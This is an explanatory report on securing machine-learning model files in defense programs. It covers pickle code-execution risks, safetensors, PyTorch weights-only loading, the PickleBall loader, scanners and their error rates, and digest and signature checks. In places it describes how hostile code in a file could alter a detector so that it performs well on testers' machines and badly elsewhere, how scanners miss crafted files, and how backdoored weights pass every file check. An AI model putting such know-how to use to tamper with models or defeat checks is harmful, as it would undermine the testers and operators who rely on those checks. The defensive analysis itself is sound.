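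The figure of 553 is probably too high as a count of exposed projects. It includes 16 Keras calls that did not specify safe mode, which is on by default, and recent releases of PyTorch also load only weights by default. The number of exposed projects therefore depends largely on which release each had installed. Regardless of the defaults, none of the recurring code patterns the researchers extracted checked a model's digest or origin before loading it.

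A defense program could end up with a flagged file if its contractor started from a public model that contained one. Of the 24 models retrained from one flagged language model, only four had switched to safetensors, a format that holds no code, and the rest kept the old file type.

### Is pickle acceptable on a closed network?

A program office that has hundreds of old pickle files, and converters that expect them, has good reason to ask whether it can keep them. On a network with no connection to the internet, it might argue as follows:

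1. A pickle does harm only if someone has put harmful instructions in it.
2. Only people with accounts on the network can write to the model store.
3. Everyone with such an account is trusted.
4. If a bad file gets in anyway, the closed network contains the damage.

It would conclude that loading pickles from its own store is an acceptable risk.

When an unmodified copy of PyTorch saves a model, it writes only the calls needed to rebuild that model, and engineers load such files every day without trouble. A closed network also keeps out the anonymous uploads and hijacked names that cause problems on public hubs, so the rates of malicious files on those hubs are weak evidence about a military store.

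The account that uploads a model file often doesn't belong to the person who created it. A government engineer may carry version 7 across the transfer point, but software on the contractor's computer wrote the file, and that computer was probably connected to the internet. Nguyen and colleagues mention an attack on Ultralytics' own software, in which altered files ran a cryptocurrency miner before the model loaded. A contractor who had installed that release would have been running an attacker's code while handling models, even if no employee was dishonest.

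Anyone with write access to a model store can supply a bad model. If the store holds pickles rather than only data files, that person can also run code on the computer of anyone who loads the file they supplied. The contractor's engineers need to upload version 8, but they don't need to run programs on the government testers' workstations, where the secret test video is. A program office could have excellent reasons to trust the engineers to upload models and still be obliged to refuse them permission to run code on those workstations.

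Many of the accounts belong to programs, such as training jobs whose credentials cover the whole storage area. If one of these jobs loaded a hostile pickle as a starting point, the pickle's code could rewrite every other pickle in the store, and each of those would run code on the next computer to load it. Background checks on staff would not prevent this, because no one would have broken any trust.

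Siddiq and colleagues describe two further attacks on public hubs. In one, an attacker takes over a respected publisher's account. In the other, an attacker alters a cached copy of a model, stored locally to avoid downloading it again. The altered copy can run its code every time it is loaded, even with no network traffic. Both attacks could happen inside a closed network once an attacker had gained access, and a network that depends on local copies has more of them to protect.

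Without an internet connection, it would be hard for hostile code to send files out or receive new instructions, but it could still delete or change data. Trail of Bits pointed out that code in a pickle file could alter the model during loading, depending on the time or the computer's name. A detector could then perform well on the testers' machines and badly elsewhere, even though both loaded the same file.

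The argument for using pickle therefore covers fewer cases than it claims to. It holds when a training job saves its progress and reloads it an hour later from a folder that no other account can write to, because pickle then gives nobody a power they didn't already have. But a registry exists to pass files between groups, and there the argument holds only if every reader would let every writer run code on their computer, which few defense programs could honestly claim.

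### What the code could reach

Siddiq and colleagues note that code that runs during loading has the same privileges as any other Python program on that computer. It can read and change whatever the user account that started the loader can. No public report describes an incident involving such code in a military training cluster, test laboratory or aircraft, so what it could likely reach in each can only be inferred from that user account's permissions.

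In a training cluster, the account that loads a model file normally needs access to the training data and a place to save models. Hostile code in the file could copy or corrupt the data and saved models, and it might find passwords for other services in the job's settings. If the cluster runs several projects without separating them properly, the code could also reach the other projects. Trail of Bits raised this concern about commercial cloud services that run their customers' models, and it would apply equally to a cluster shared by several military programs.

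The test laboratory has less computing power, but an attack there might do more harm. The account that loads the model must be able to read the secret test video, and it may also be able to write the scores. Hostile code could copy the video to train a later model, or raise the scores of a model that should fail. When testers move to real hardware, the same workstation may also control the equipment on the bench.

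The aircraft may receive only the converted files, not the pickle. If the onboard loader does read pickles, code in the pickle could reach the video feed and the detections, and hide a truck from the operator without changing the weights on disk. Whether it could also reach the radio or the flight controls depends on how the designers separated the aircraft's computers. A well-designed aircraft would keep those systems separate from the one that loads the model, but a small drone with a single computer might not.

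The conversion machine is therefore a sensible place to apply TensorFlow's advice about sandboxes. A defense program could convert each incoming model under an account that can read only one file, write to only one folder and use no network, then erase the environment before the next job. Hostile code would have little to steal or damage there, but it could still tamper with the converted model, so the testers would need to examine the converted file as well as the original.

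## File formats and loaders that limit what a file can do

A sandbox limits the damage that hostile code in a model file can do, but the code still runs. Engineers can stop it from running in two ways. They can save the weights in a format that cannot call functions, which protects anyone who opens the file with a sound reader. Or they can keep their pickle files and open them with a loader that refuses most calls, though this protects only the computers that have the loader installed and switched on.

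### A format with no place for a function call

Hugging Face introduced the safetensors format in 2022 to replace pickle for storing weights. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, a file has three parts. The first eight bytes give the length of the header, which is JSON text that lists each array of numbers by name, with its number type, shape and position. The rest of the file contains the numbers.

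Suppose one very small layer of the vehicle detector has six weights, in two rows of three, and two further numbers that it adds to its results, called biases. Each number takes four bytes, which the header records as type "F32". The header would be:

```
{"layer1.weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]},
"layer1.bias":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[24,32]}}
```

On a single line, this text takes 134 bytes, so the whole file has 174:

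| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1–8 | The number 134, the length of the header |
| 9–142 | The header |
| 143–166 | The six weights |
| 167–174 | The two biases |

The loader reads the header, finds "layer1.weight", and copies the first 24 bytes after the header into an array of two rows and three columns. The header has no field for a function to call. If an attacker replaced "layer1.weight" with the name of a Python function that deletes files, the loader would treat that name as the label of an array.

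The loader also checks that the header is consistent. For example, a header that assigned six four-byte numbers anything other than 24 bytes would cause an error. The arrays must fill the data section without gaps or overlaps, which prevents anyone from hiding a second file in unused space. The loader limits the header to 100 megabytes, which stops an attacker from tying up the computer with an enormous one. It does not check the numbers in the arrays, which can include infinities.

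The weights file does not contain the rest of the model artifact, namely the arithmetic, the settings and any code. Someone who changed those could change the detections without touching the weights file.

ONNX, a data format engineers use to move models between libraries, stores a model's plan of operations as well as its weights. Digregorio and colleagues note that the plan can use only a limited set of predefined operators. This limit excludes some models, and many from scikit-learn, a popular library for simpler kinds of machine learning, have no working conversion to ONNX.

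Safetensors is now the default format for distributing models on Hugging Face. Hugging Face handed the project to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, and *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes work toward using the format within PyTorch. Joint government guidance published in March 2026 recommends formats like Safetensors.

### PyTorch's weights-only loading

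An ordinary PyTorch file is a ZIP archive. It contains a pickle that describes how to assemble the model and separate files that hold the raw numbers. In weights-only loading, PyTorch runs the pickle's instructions in its own restricted interpreter. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, this interpreter cannot import anything while it loads a file, and it calls only the functions needed to rebuild arrays of weights and simple values such as text and lists. If the file names any other function, loading stops with an error.

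PyTorch added this mode as an option in 2022 and made it the default in release 2.6, on January 29, 2025. *BC-Breaking Change*, mikaylagawarecki's notice to developers, gives a recent example of the danger, in which an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, attacked a large training cluster by putting code into saved models. The intern was an insider, so the case also counts against relying on a closed network.

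Under the new default, old files that hold only a table of named weights still load, but those that hold a whole model object fail. The error message suggests either adding the missing functions to the permitted list or turning weights-only loading off. For old files that contain a whole model, PyTorch's documentation recommends turning it off, which removes the protection. Armed forces that have kept models for years may have many such files. An administrator can override individual programs with a setting that forces weights-only loading on every PyTorch load, which would suit a test laboratory.

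The restricted interpreter has had serious flaws of its own. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability catalog of Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes one that let a crafted file run commands even with weights-only loading on, and gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The flaw affected release 2.5.1 and earlier, so users who had already moved to 2.6 when the entry appeared in April 2025 were safe.

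A second flaw became public in January 2026. A crafted file could corrupt memory and potentially run code, according to MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-24747* (2026). An assessment in that record, made three days after publication, lists no exploitation. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed the flaw, but Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, packaged in two Debian releases, as vulnerable. A defense program that freezes its software after testing could likewise have the right setting turned on and still be exposed to a known flaw.

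According to PyTorch's documentation, weights-only loading narrows the opportunities for attack, but memory corruption might still be possible, and the mode does not protect against a file built to crash or overload the computer.

### PickleBall: a list of permitted calls for each library

Weights-only loading starts from the same short list of allowed functions for every model. Libraries that save their own kinds of object need functions that aren't on the list, and some turn the protection off. The text-processing library flair does this, so a program that uses flair loads unrestricted pickles even if its programmer never chose to.

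Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, describe a loader that works out a separate list for each library. It reads the library's source code and does not need to see the model file. The user names the class, Python's term for a kind of object, that the file should contain. PickleBall then proceeds as follows:

1. If the class has its own method for rebuilding saved objects, PickleBall permits the function that this method names. It adds the types of the function's inputs to a queue.
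2. If the class has no such method, PickleBall permits the loader to create objects of that class. It adds the class's variants, and the types of everything stored inside it, to the queue.
3. PickleBall repeats this for each class in the queue until none is left.

A vehicle detector contains layers, which contain arrays of weights that a particular function rebuilds from bytes. PickleBall would follow this chain to that function and permit it. It would not reach a function that starts another program, because no part of a detector needs to do that.

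PickleBall replaces Python's pickle loader and enforces one list of what a file may import, which can exceed a thousand entries, and another of the functions it may call, which has only about 60. If a file tries to import something that is not permitted, PickleBall inserts an inert placeholder and raises an error only if something later uses the placeholder. This allows more models to load, because many contain leftovers from training that are not used to make predictions.

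The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and on 84 malicious ones. They counted a benign model as loaded only if it also gave the same output as it did with the ordinary loader. PickleBall loaded 201 of them, or 79.8%, against 157, or 62.3%, for weights-only loading. Both blocked all 84 malicious models. The totals hide large differences between libraries:

| Models | Number tested | Loaded by weights-only | Loaded by PickleBall |
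|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11 (Ultralytics) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| Twelve other libraries | 157 | 157 | 155 |
| Malicious models | 84 | 0 | 0 |

Weights-only loading worked for every model from twelve libraries and none from the other four. PickleBall's advantage comes entirely from those four, and PickleBall did worst on the object detectors that a drone program would be most likely to use. Most of the YOLO failures occurred because the files refer to the same part of the library by two different names, and PickleBall's list contains only one of them.

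A user could add the missing functions by hand, but *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of these detectors rely on a general Python function that fetches any named part of an object. Permitting that function for a harmless detector would also make it available to a hostile file.

PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models, which is encouraging but limited evidence. Two earlier scanning projects had found 82 of them on Hugging Face, and Kellas and colleagues built the other two. All 84 called functions that no model needs. An attacker who knew which functions were permitted might combine them to do harm. The researchers know of no such attack but say they cannot rule one out. PickleBall also relies on the library's source code being safe, so it offers no protection if an attacker has altered the library, as happened to Ultralytics.

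PickleBall is fast enough for routine use. It took a median of 14 seconds to produce a list, and enforcing the list added less than 2% to the median loading time. It is still a research prototype, and the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before the tool could analyze them.

### How much pickle remains

In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that 44.9% contained pickle files. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) notes that repositories with pickles had 2.1 billion downloads a month, up from 500 million two years earlier. But about 1.7 billion of the more recent total came from repositories that also offered safetensors, and the count does not show which file people loaded.

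Pickle is much less common in newer model repositories. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had passed 1,000 monthly downloads. Only 9.3% contained pickles, though the publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The earlier survey's figure was 44.9%, but it included old repositories, so the difference does not show that pickle use fell that far in a year. More likely, publishers of new models have mostly stopped using pickle, while the old files remain available.

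Among all models, including the many that hardly anyone downloads, Siddiq and colleagues put the share using safetensors at only 6.6%. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the format only slightly more common among the most downloaded tenth of 66,909 models than among the bottom four-fifths.

All these counts come from a public hub. A military registry that keeps old model versions for as long as the aircraft stay in service would probably resemble the hub's older files more than its newer ones.

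### Why a safe format does not make a model safe

In a survey by Digregorio and colleagues, security-focused names and documentation led machine-learning practitioners to trust settings in which the researchers had just found flaws. A format's reputation could mislead a program office in the same way. The claim that a safe format makes the model safe rests on several premises, some much stronger than others.

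A safetensors file cannot make the loader call a function, so permission to upload a model no longer gives someone the ability to run code on the testers' workstations.

The claim also holds only if the software reading the file has no exploitable flaw. Safetensors has an advantage here because its format is simple. Hugging Face counts about 400 lines of code in the Safetensors library, against 210,000 for HDF5, an older format that Keras used. Kellas and colleagues also cite independent security audits of Safetensors. Other data formats have a weaker record, as the flaws in Keras and Skops showed.

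A safe format helps only if the loader opens the safe file and no others. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle beside it for older software, and an old script may still open the pickle. The publisher's Python scripts can also introduce code. Kellas and colleagues found retrained versions of well-known language models, including Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1, that came with an extra pickle holding the training settings. To benefit from a safe format, a program has to check every file in the artifact and remove the ones it does not need.

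The last premise is false, because a model that runs no hostile code while loading may still not behave as its testers found. A backdoor consists of ordinary numbers. If someone changed one of the six weights in the example above, the header would still be correct, every array would still fit its space, and the file would load without an error. Kellas and colleagues exclude altered weights from the threats that PickleBall addresses. No file format could detect them, because a format defines how to store a number but not what its value should be.

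### Converting old models

Converting an old pickle requires loading it, and weights-only loading is the safest way to do that when it works. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles, and 15.4% contained at least one model that weights-only loading would reject. The other repositories' models could probably be converted without running any function outside PyTorch's list of allowed functions. A rejected file needs the ordinary loader, run on an isolated machine of the kind described above.

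Loading an old file may also require old software, sometimes one exact release of a library. If the contractor wrote its own layers and has lost the code, engineers may have to reconstruct those layers' arithmetic before they can use the converted weights.

Using someone else's conversion service adds another risk. In 2024, The Hacker News reported that the security company HiddenLayer had found that attackers could hijack Hugging Face's service for converting models to safetensors, a format meant to be safer, and tamper with any model that passed through it.

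The program then has to show that the new file behaves like the old one. If the conversion keeps the same number type, engineers can compare the weights exactly. PyTorch's archive makes this easier because it stores the raw numbers in separate files, which a checking tool can read without running the pickle. The comparison would also reveal whether code in the pickle had altered the weights during loading.

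A converted model can have the same weights as the original but lose the sharing between layers. In some models, two layers share one array, so a change to one layer changes both. PyTorch's own format preserves this link, but safetensors does not let arrays overlap in the file. A careless conversion could store two separate copies, which would not affect detection but would let the layers become different when the contractor next retrained the model.

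The settings and code around the weights can also differ, so testers should run both versions on the same video. For the vehicle detector, the video that the operational testers keep secret would be a good choice. Kellas and colleagues made a similar comparison with the models that PickleBall had loaded with placeholders. They ran the detectors on a large public set of test images and got the same results as with the ordinary loader.

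Conversion to ONNX or to a chip's own format is harder to check, because the outputs may differ slightly. The defense program has to set the largest difference it will accept, preferably before anyone sees the results. A few missed trucks might not show up in an average over all the video, so testers would also need to check individual detections. The computing costs little, but the engineers' time and any repeated tests could be expensive. Officials must also decide whether the old approval covers the new file.

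A program with hundreds of old models should first convert those that still pass between the contractor, the testers and the operating units. Retired models can stay unconverted in an archive that nobody opens. The program should convert version 6 of the vehicle detector with the first group, because a unit that has to return to it at short notice will have no time to convert and test it.

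## What scanners find in model files

Before a defense program converts an old pickle or accepts a new one from a contractor, it can scan the file for hostile instructions. The scanner inspects the file without loading it, so the instructions don't run. It reports what it finds, and someone then decides whether to open the file. Weights-only loading and PickleBall instead refuse unlisted calls while the file is loading.

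### Ways to inspect a file

The simplest scanners compare the names of the functions that a pickle imports with a list. A list of forbidden functions contains those with obvious harmful uses, such as running a system command. Nobody can finish such a list because, according to Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), it would have to cover virtually every Python library in existence.

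Trail of Bits therefore gave its own scanner, Fickling, a list of permitted functions. Its engineers looked through 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories and listed the harmless functions they found. A function qualifies only if it cannot run code, read or change parts of an object, fetch other Python functions, or load another pickle. Fickling flags everything else, so a function its makers never considered causes a false alarm rather than a missed attack.

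A scanner using either kind of list classifies a function by its name, but many functions have both harmless and malicious uses. Some object detectors, for example, need Python's `getattr`, which fetches any named part of an object. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found 3,775 uses of it in public model files, none of them malicious.

Other scanners trace what the instructions would do. Zhao and colleagues' tool, MalHug, rebuilds readable Python code from a model file and follows data through it. Code that sends a user's login name to a server is suspicious, even though reading the name and contacting a server are each ordinary.

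DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues published in 2026, imitates the pickle machine step by step. When a file calls a function outside PyTorch's permitted list, DITTO substitutes an inert stand-in and records how later steps use it. It then discards the routine steps, which reduced 258 recorded steps to two for one malicious file. A large language model checks the remaining steps to determine whether the file does anything besides rebuild a model.

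A scanner can also learn from examples. In *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) trained a classifier on files they had labeled malicious or harmless. It calculates the share of instructions of each type, such as GLOBAL or REDUCE, in each file and learns which mixtures are typical of malicious files. It ignores which functions a file calls, so it needs no list of functions. However, an analyst who receives an alarm learns only that the file's mixture resembled those of malicious files.

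### What Hugging Face checks

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files and shows users the results. Its *Malware Scanning* page explains that ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, scans every file each time someone uploads a change. A separate check lists the functions that a pickle imports and highlights suspicious ones. The *Pickle Scanning* page warns that this check is "not 100% foolproof" and that staff maintain its lists as best they can. The same page states that ClamAV does not cover pickle attacks, but Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has since updated it to look for them.

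Hugging Face also displays results from outside companies. It added Protect AI's scanner in October 2024, JFrog's in March 2025, and VirusTotal (2025), which combines the verdicts of many antivirus programs, in October 2025. JFrog's scanner analyzes any code it finds because, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, such code "is not always malicious". In its product announcement, JFrog says that this removes more than 96% of other scanners' false alarms and that it exposed 25 previously unknown malicious models.

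Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions and flagged 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Hugging Face warns users about an unsafe file and advises the owner to remove it.

A file may show no warning because its scan is still pending or has failed. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,125 files in popular new repositories that seemed likely to contain pickles, and 1,266 had no valid scan result. At least 685 of those were pickles. A contractor who downloaded one and saw no warning could easily have assumed that Hugging Face had cleared it.

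Scanners also miss malicious files that they do examine, and researchers have repeatedly built such files that scanners failed to flag. In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code but had not been marked unsafe. The code would have connected the user's computer to an outside address. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial of a new method than an active attack. It reported them on January 20, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours, according to *nullifAI*, a record of the case by the open-source foundation CNCF. The scanner that missed them now handles such files better.

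### How well scanners performed in tests

MalHug gives the best early estimate of how rare malicious models are. In 2024 it ran for three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Zhao and colleagues confirmed 91 of 705,991 models as malicious, or about one in 7,800, by analyzing the code automatically and then reading it. Some were harmless demonstrations by researchers, while others gave an outsider control of the computer. The team also found nine malicious scripts for loading datasets, which a scan of model files alone would have missed. One of these scripts stole browser passwords.

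The study could not calculate what share of the malicious models MalHug caught, because nobody knew how many the collection contained. SafePickle's and DITTO's developers did measure the share caught, using files they had labeled by hand. Qin and colleagues also ran three list-based scanners on DITTO's test files.

| Scanner | Test files | Malicious files detected | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
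| SafePickle | From its own collection of 79 malicious and 648 harmless files | 87.5% | 3% |
| SafePickle | Another team's 82 malicious and 255 harmless files | 93% | 39% |
| DITTO | 92 malicious and 959 harmless files | 100% | 0.7% |
| PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses | Same as DITTO | 100% | 28.7% |
| ModelScan, from Protect AI | Same as DITTO | 91.6% | 4.9% |
| Fickling | Same as DITTO | 98.8% | 99.5% |

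The percentages for the list-based scanners exclude files they could not process. This matters most for ModelScan, which completed only 79% of its scans.

SafePickle's 87.5% detection rate probably means it caught 14 of just 16 malicious files. The published percentages fit a test on 16 malicious and 130 harmless files, about a fifth of the collection. The test on another team's files is closer to what a new user would face, because SafePickle had not trained on them. It still caught most of the malicious files but flagged 39% of the harmless ones. Ohayon and colleagues also report that it caught nine files built to defeat scanners and five real attacks. These detections are less impressive because a classifier that flags so many unfamiliar harmless files will flag many unfamiliar malicious ones too, whether or not it recognizes the attack.

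DITTO's results are better, and Qin and colleagues checked their labels more carefully than most. They removed one file from the malicious group after running it in a sandbox and finding that it did no harm. But 83 of the 92 malicious files came from the collection already used to test PickleBall, and Qin and colleagues made the other nine to demonstrate gaps they designed DITTO to close. Even if the 92 were a random sample of future attacks, catching all of them would be consistent with missing about 3% in the long run. Since the files mostly contain known types of attack, the test provides little evidence about new types.

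DITTO's accuracy also depends on its language model. A defense program would probably have to replace the default, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with a small OpenAI model but made no mistakes with a small Google model. The 24 missed files were demonstrations that did something trivial, such as printing a message, and the OpenAI model classified them as harmless. In some false alarms, the default model's output correctly described a file as harmless but labeled it malicious.

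Qin and colleagues warn that using a language model on someone else's servers could reveal details of a confidential model. A defense program would therefore want to run a language model on its own network, and it would have to repeat the test with that language model before relying on the published rates.

The results for list-based scanners vary even more between studies. Trail of Bits reported that Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones, although its engineers had made the malicious files by inserting code into clean files. Qin and colleagues found that Fickling flagged nearly everything, probably because they used its default list, which permits only a few basic functions, while Trail of Bits tested the longer list it had built for machine learning. ModelScan flagged 4.9% of the harmless files tested by Qin and colleagues and all of those tested by Ohayon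 and colleagues, who counted any reported issue as an alarm. A program office should therefore measure a scanner's false alarms on its own files, with the settings it intends to use.

Object detectors seem especially likely to cause false alarms. Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 popular files in their survey that Hugging Face had marked as unsafe and found nothing malicious. Most were retrained YOLO models from the Ultralytics family, so a contractor who built the vehicle detector from one of those could expect the same warning.

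### Why most alarms are false

Malicious files are so rare that even an accurate scanner will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that a program scans 10,000 files, of which five are malicious. The scanner detects 95% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On average, the results would be:

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.75 | 99.95 | 104.7 |
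| Not flagged | 0.25 | 9,895.05 | 9,895.3 |
| Total | 5 | 9,995 | 10,000 |

About 100 of the 105 alarms are false, so a flagged file has less than a 5% chance of being malicious. If an analyst needs an hour for each alarm, the team will spend 100 hours on harmless files to find four or five bad ones. With PickleScan's false-alarm rate of 28.7%, the team would spend almost 2,900 hours on harmless files. Analysts who have seen dozens of false alarms in a row may also start to dismiss new alarms without looking.

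The scanner misses 5% of malicious files, which is an average of 0.25 files out of five. If detections are independent, it has about a 77% chance of catching all five and a 23% chance of missing at least one, which may be enough for an attacker.

Passing the scan still lowers the chance that a file is malicious, from one in 2,000 to about one in 40,000. This calculation assumes that the scanner detects 95% of malicious files, but the detection rate could be much lower for a new kind of attack.

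### A small registry with known suppliers

A defense registry might hold 200 model files from four contractors. A scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about two of them, and an engineer could investigate both and ask the contractor why the file needs the flagged function. A public hub with millions of uploads would have too many false alarms to handle this way.

A contractor saves every version of the vehicle detector with the same software, so a harmless function that triggers an alarm in version 7 will probably trigger one in version 8 as well. The program office could prevent these alarms by adding the function to the permitted list, but that would also admit a hostile file that used the same function. It is safer to make an exception for one exact file, after someone has examined it.

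The number of malicious files among the 200 is much harder to estimate. MalHug's figure of one in 7,800 comes from a site where anyone can upload a model. Known suppliers are less likely to send a malicious file on purpose, but a foreign intelligence service might break into a contractor's computer and alter a file there. An attacker that skilled and patient could test the file against public scanners beforehand. Detection rates measured on public uploads would then overstate the chance of catching it.

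The program office can measure its scanner's false-alarm rate on its own files, but it cannot measure the detection rate because it has no collection of real attacks on military models. It can still check that the scanner is working by periodically running a harmless test file through its own system, similar to the file Hugging Face keeps in a demonstration repository that its scanners are supposed to flag.

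A program office with few suppliers can also avoid some of this guesswork by requiring weights in safetensors and rejecting any delivery that contains a pickle. Software can identify a pickle far more reliably than it can determine whether the pickle is malicious.

### Why a scanner cannot check the weights

Code scanners look for instructions that a model file should not contain, so they miss backdoors, which consist of ordinary numbers in the model's weights. If someone replaced the current model with a backdoored one, or just with an older version, the scanner would pass the file.

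Comparing the new weights with the old ones would not help much either. A legitimate version 8 would differ from version 7 in millions of places, so a small malicious change could be less noticeable than a legitimate update.

Inspecting a file alone cannot establish whether it holds the approved model, because that depends on which file the testers examined. Comparing the file's digest with one recorded at the time of the test can settle the question, but finding a backdoor that was in the model before the testers received it would require testing the model's behavior.

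Product descriptions can obscure this limit. VirusTotal's announcement mentions hidden backdoors and poisoned training data as risks, but the model-file tools it says it is adding look for dangerous loading instructions. IT Brief New Zealand lists backdoors among the threats that JFrog's scanner checks for. In computer security, "backdoor" often means code that lets an outsider into a computer, which a scanner may well find, so a buyer should ask which kind of backdoor the seller means.

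### When to scan

The best time to scan a model is when it enters the program's network, before anyone has loaded it. In Qin and colleagues' test, the list-based scanners took about a fifth of a second per file and DITTO took about four seconds, so scanning even a large delivery would hardly delay the testers.

The scan should cover the whole delivery, including scripts and any files for loading data. If the scanner fails to process a file, the program should hold that file back rather than treat it as clean. Files that pass but contain pickles should go to the isolated conversion machine, since the scanner may have missed something.

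A program should also record which scanner version it used and rescan its stored pickles after important updates. Hugging Face's scanner improved after the 2025 discovery, but results from before the change would not reflect it.

McRee, writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors computer attacks, recommends another scan just before deployment, in case someone has compromised the model in storage. That scan could catch hostile code added to the file, but not a change to the weights. Comparing the file's digest with one recorded at the time of testing would catch both.

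## What hashes and signatures prove about a model

Comparing a model file's digest with a recorded one is reliable only if the recorded digest is correct. Anyone who can replace both the model and the record can make the wrong model pass. A signature protects the record, and it lets a loader with no connection to the registry check who vouched for the model.

### What a digest shows

A hash function turns a file of any size into a digest, a short output of fixed length. The same file always produces the same digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits, usually displayed as 64 letters and digits. The digest of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one weight in the vehicle detector would alter its digest just as completely, so comparing digests can show that the file changed but not whether the change was large or harmful.

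Two different files can in principle share a digest, because there are far more possible files than digests. To replace version 7 unnoticed, an attacker would need a second file with version 7's digest. Each try has one chance in 2^256 of matching, so the search would take about 2^256 tries. Finding any two files with the same digest is easier, because each new file could match any of the earlier ones. A collection of 2^128 files contains about 2^255 pairs, which makes a match fairly likely. But a machine that tried a billion billion files a second would still need about 11 trillion years to try 2^128 files.

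An attacker who breaks into a registry usually has to make a different file with the same digest as the existing version 7. Making two new files whose digests match is easier, and an intruder on the contractor's computer could use such a pair. The intruder could prepare a good detector and a bad one with the same digest, let the testers approve the good one, and swap in the bad one later. SHA-256 makes both attacks impractical, but researchers have produced matching pairs for two older hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1. A program whose old test reports contain only MD5 or SHA-1 digests should compute SHA-256 digests while it still has copies it trusts.

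### One list for several files

The converted vehicle detector might consist of three files. Its manifest lists each of them with its digest, shown here with invented values cut to eight characters:

| File | Contents | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| detector.xml | The model's structure | 7c19e0b4 |
| detector.bin | The weights | a35f02d8 |
| settings.json | Image size and confidence threshold | 19be64c7 |

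The settings belong in the manifest because they also affect what the operator sees. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.25 to 0.95 could make most trucks disappear from the screen without changing any weights.

To check the model, software computes the digest of each file and compares it with the one in the manifest. It should also reject any file that the manifest does not list, because the loader might open a stray pickle or Python script. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the change log for the main open-source tool for signing models, users have been able to ignore unlisted files since release 1.1.0. A defense program should leave that option off.

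A manifest in the same folder as the model protects against accidents, such as an interrupted copy or a technician who pastes version 6's weights into version 7's folder. But an attacker who can write to the folder can replace detector.bin and put the new file's digest in the manifest, and every comparison will then succeed.

The program could instead compute a digest of the manifest and print it in the test report, which the registry's users cannot edit. The software company Red Hat builds a version of the signing tool with a command that outputs a single digest for a whole model, according to the tool's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. For a few models on one network, printing the digest takes little work and is hard to defeat. It becomes awkward when hundreds of aircraft each need a trustworthy copy of every new digest. With signatures, each aircraft needs only one trusted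 key to check every later manifest.

### Signing the manifest

The signer's software generates two linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key for everyone else. Signing and checking then work like this:

```
signature = Sign(private key, manifest)
Verify(public key, manifest, signature) = accept or reject
```

Verification accepts a signature only if it was made with the matching private key for that exact manifest. If the method is sound, nobody without the private key can produce an acceptable signature for a new manifest, even after studying thousands of earlier signatures.

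The signature covers only the list of file digests, so a loader that checked the signature but did not recompute the digests would accept replaced weights. If both checks succeed, someone with the private key signed this list, and the files match it. The checks do not show whether that person tested the model or whether it works.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to do this. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer developed it with others through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The tool for it comes from Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the signature file has three layers:

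1. A statement contains the manifest, as pairs of file names and digests.
2. An envelope holds the statement and the signature over it.
3. A bundle adds whatever the verifier needs to check the signer's key, such as a certificate.

The bundle is a separate file, so signing does not alter the model and works the same way for safetensors, ONNX and pickle files. The statement can also hold other information, such as a description of the model's purpose, but the developers left that for later releases.

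To verify a model, the tool checks the signature, recomputes the digests and compares them with the signed list. The user must specify the expected signer because the tool has no default. An attacker can validly sign a bad model with their own key, so a loader that accepts any valid signature offers no protection. The setting that specifies the right key needs as much protection as the model.

Google recommends signing a model during training and verifying it whenever someone uploads it, deploys it or uses it to train another model. In the example, the testers would verify version 7 when it arrives, and the conversion machine would verify it again before opening it. Someone also has to sign the converted files so the aircraft's loader can check them before reading them.

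### Which keys work without a network

The simplest arrangement is one long-lived key pair. The program keeps the private key and installs the public key on every aircraft, which can then verify models without an outside service. But if someone steals the private key, the program has to replace the public key on every aircraft.

With certificates, an aircraft does not need every signer's key in advance. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a named person or organization until a certain date. The aircraft stores the authority's certificate and can then accept new signers the authority has certified. The authority can also revoke a certificate early, but an aircraft cannot detect this until it receives an updated list of revoked certificates.

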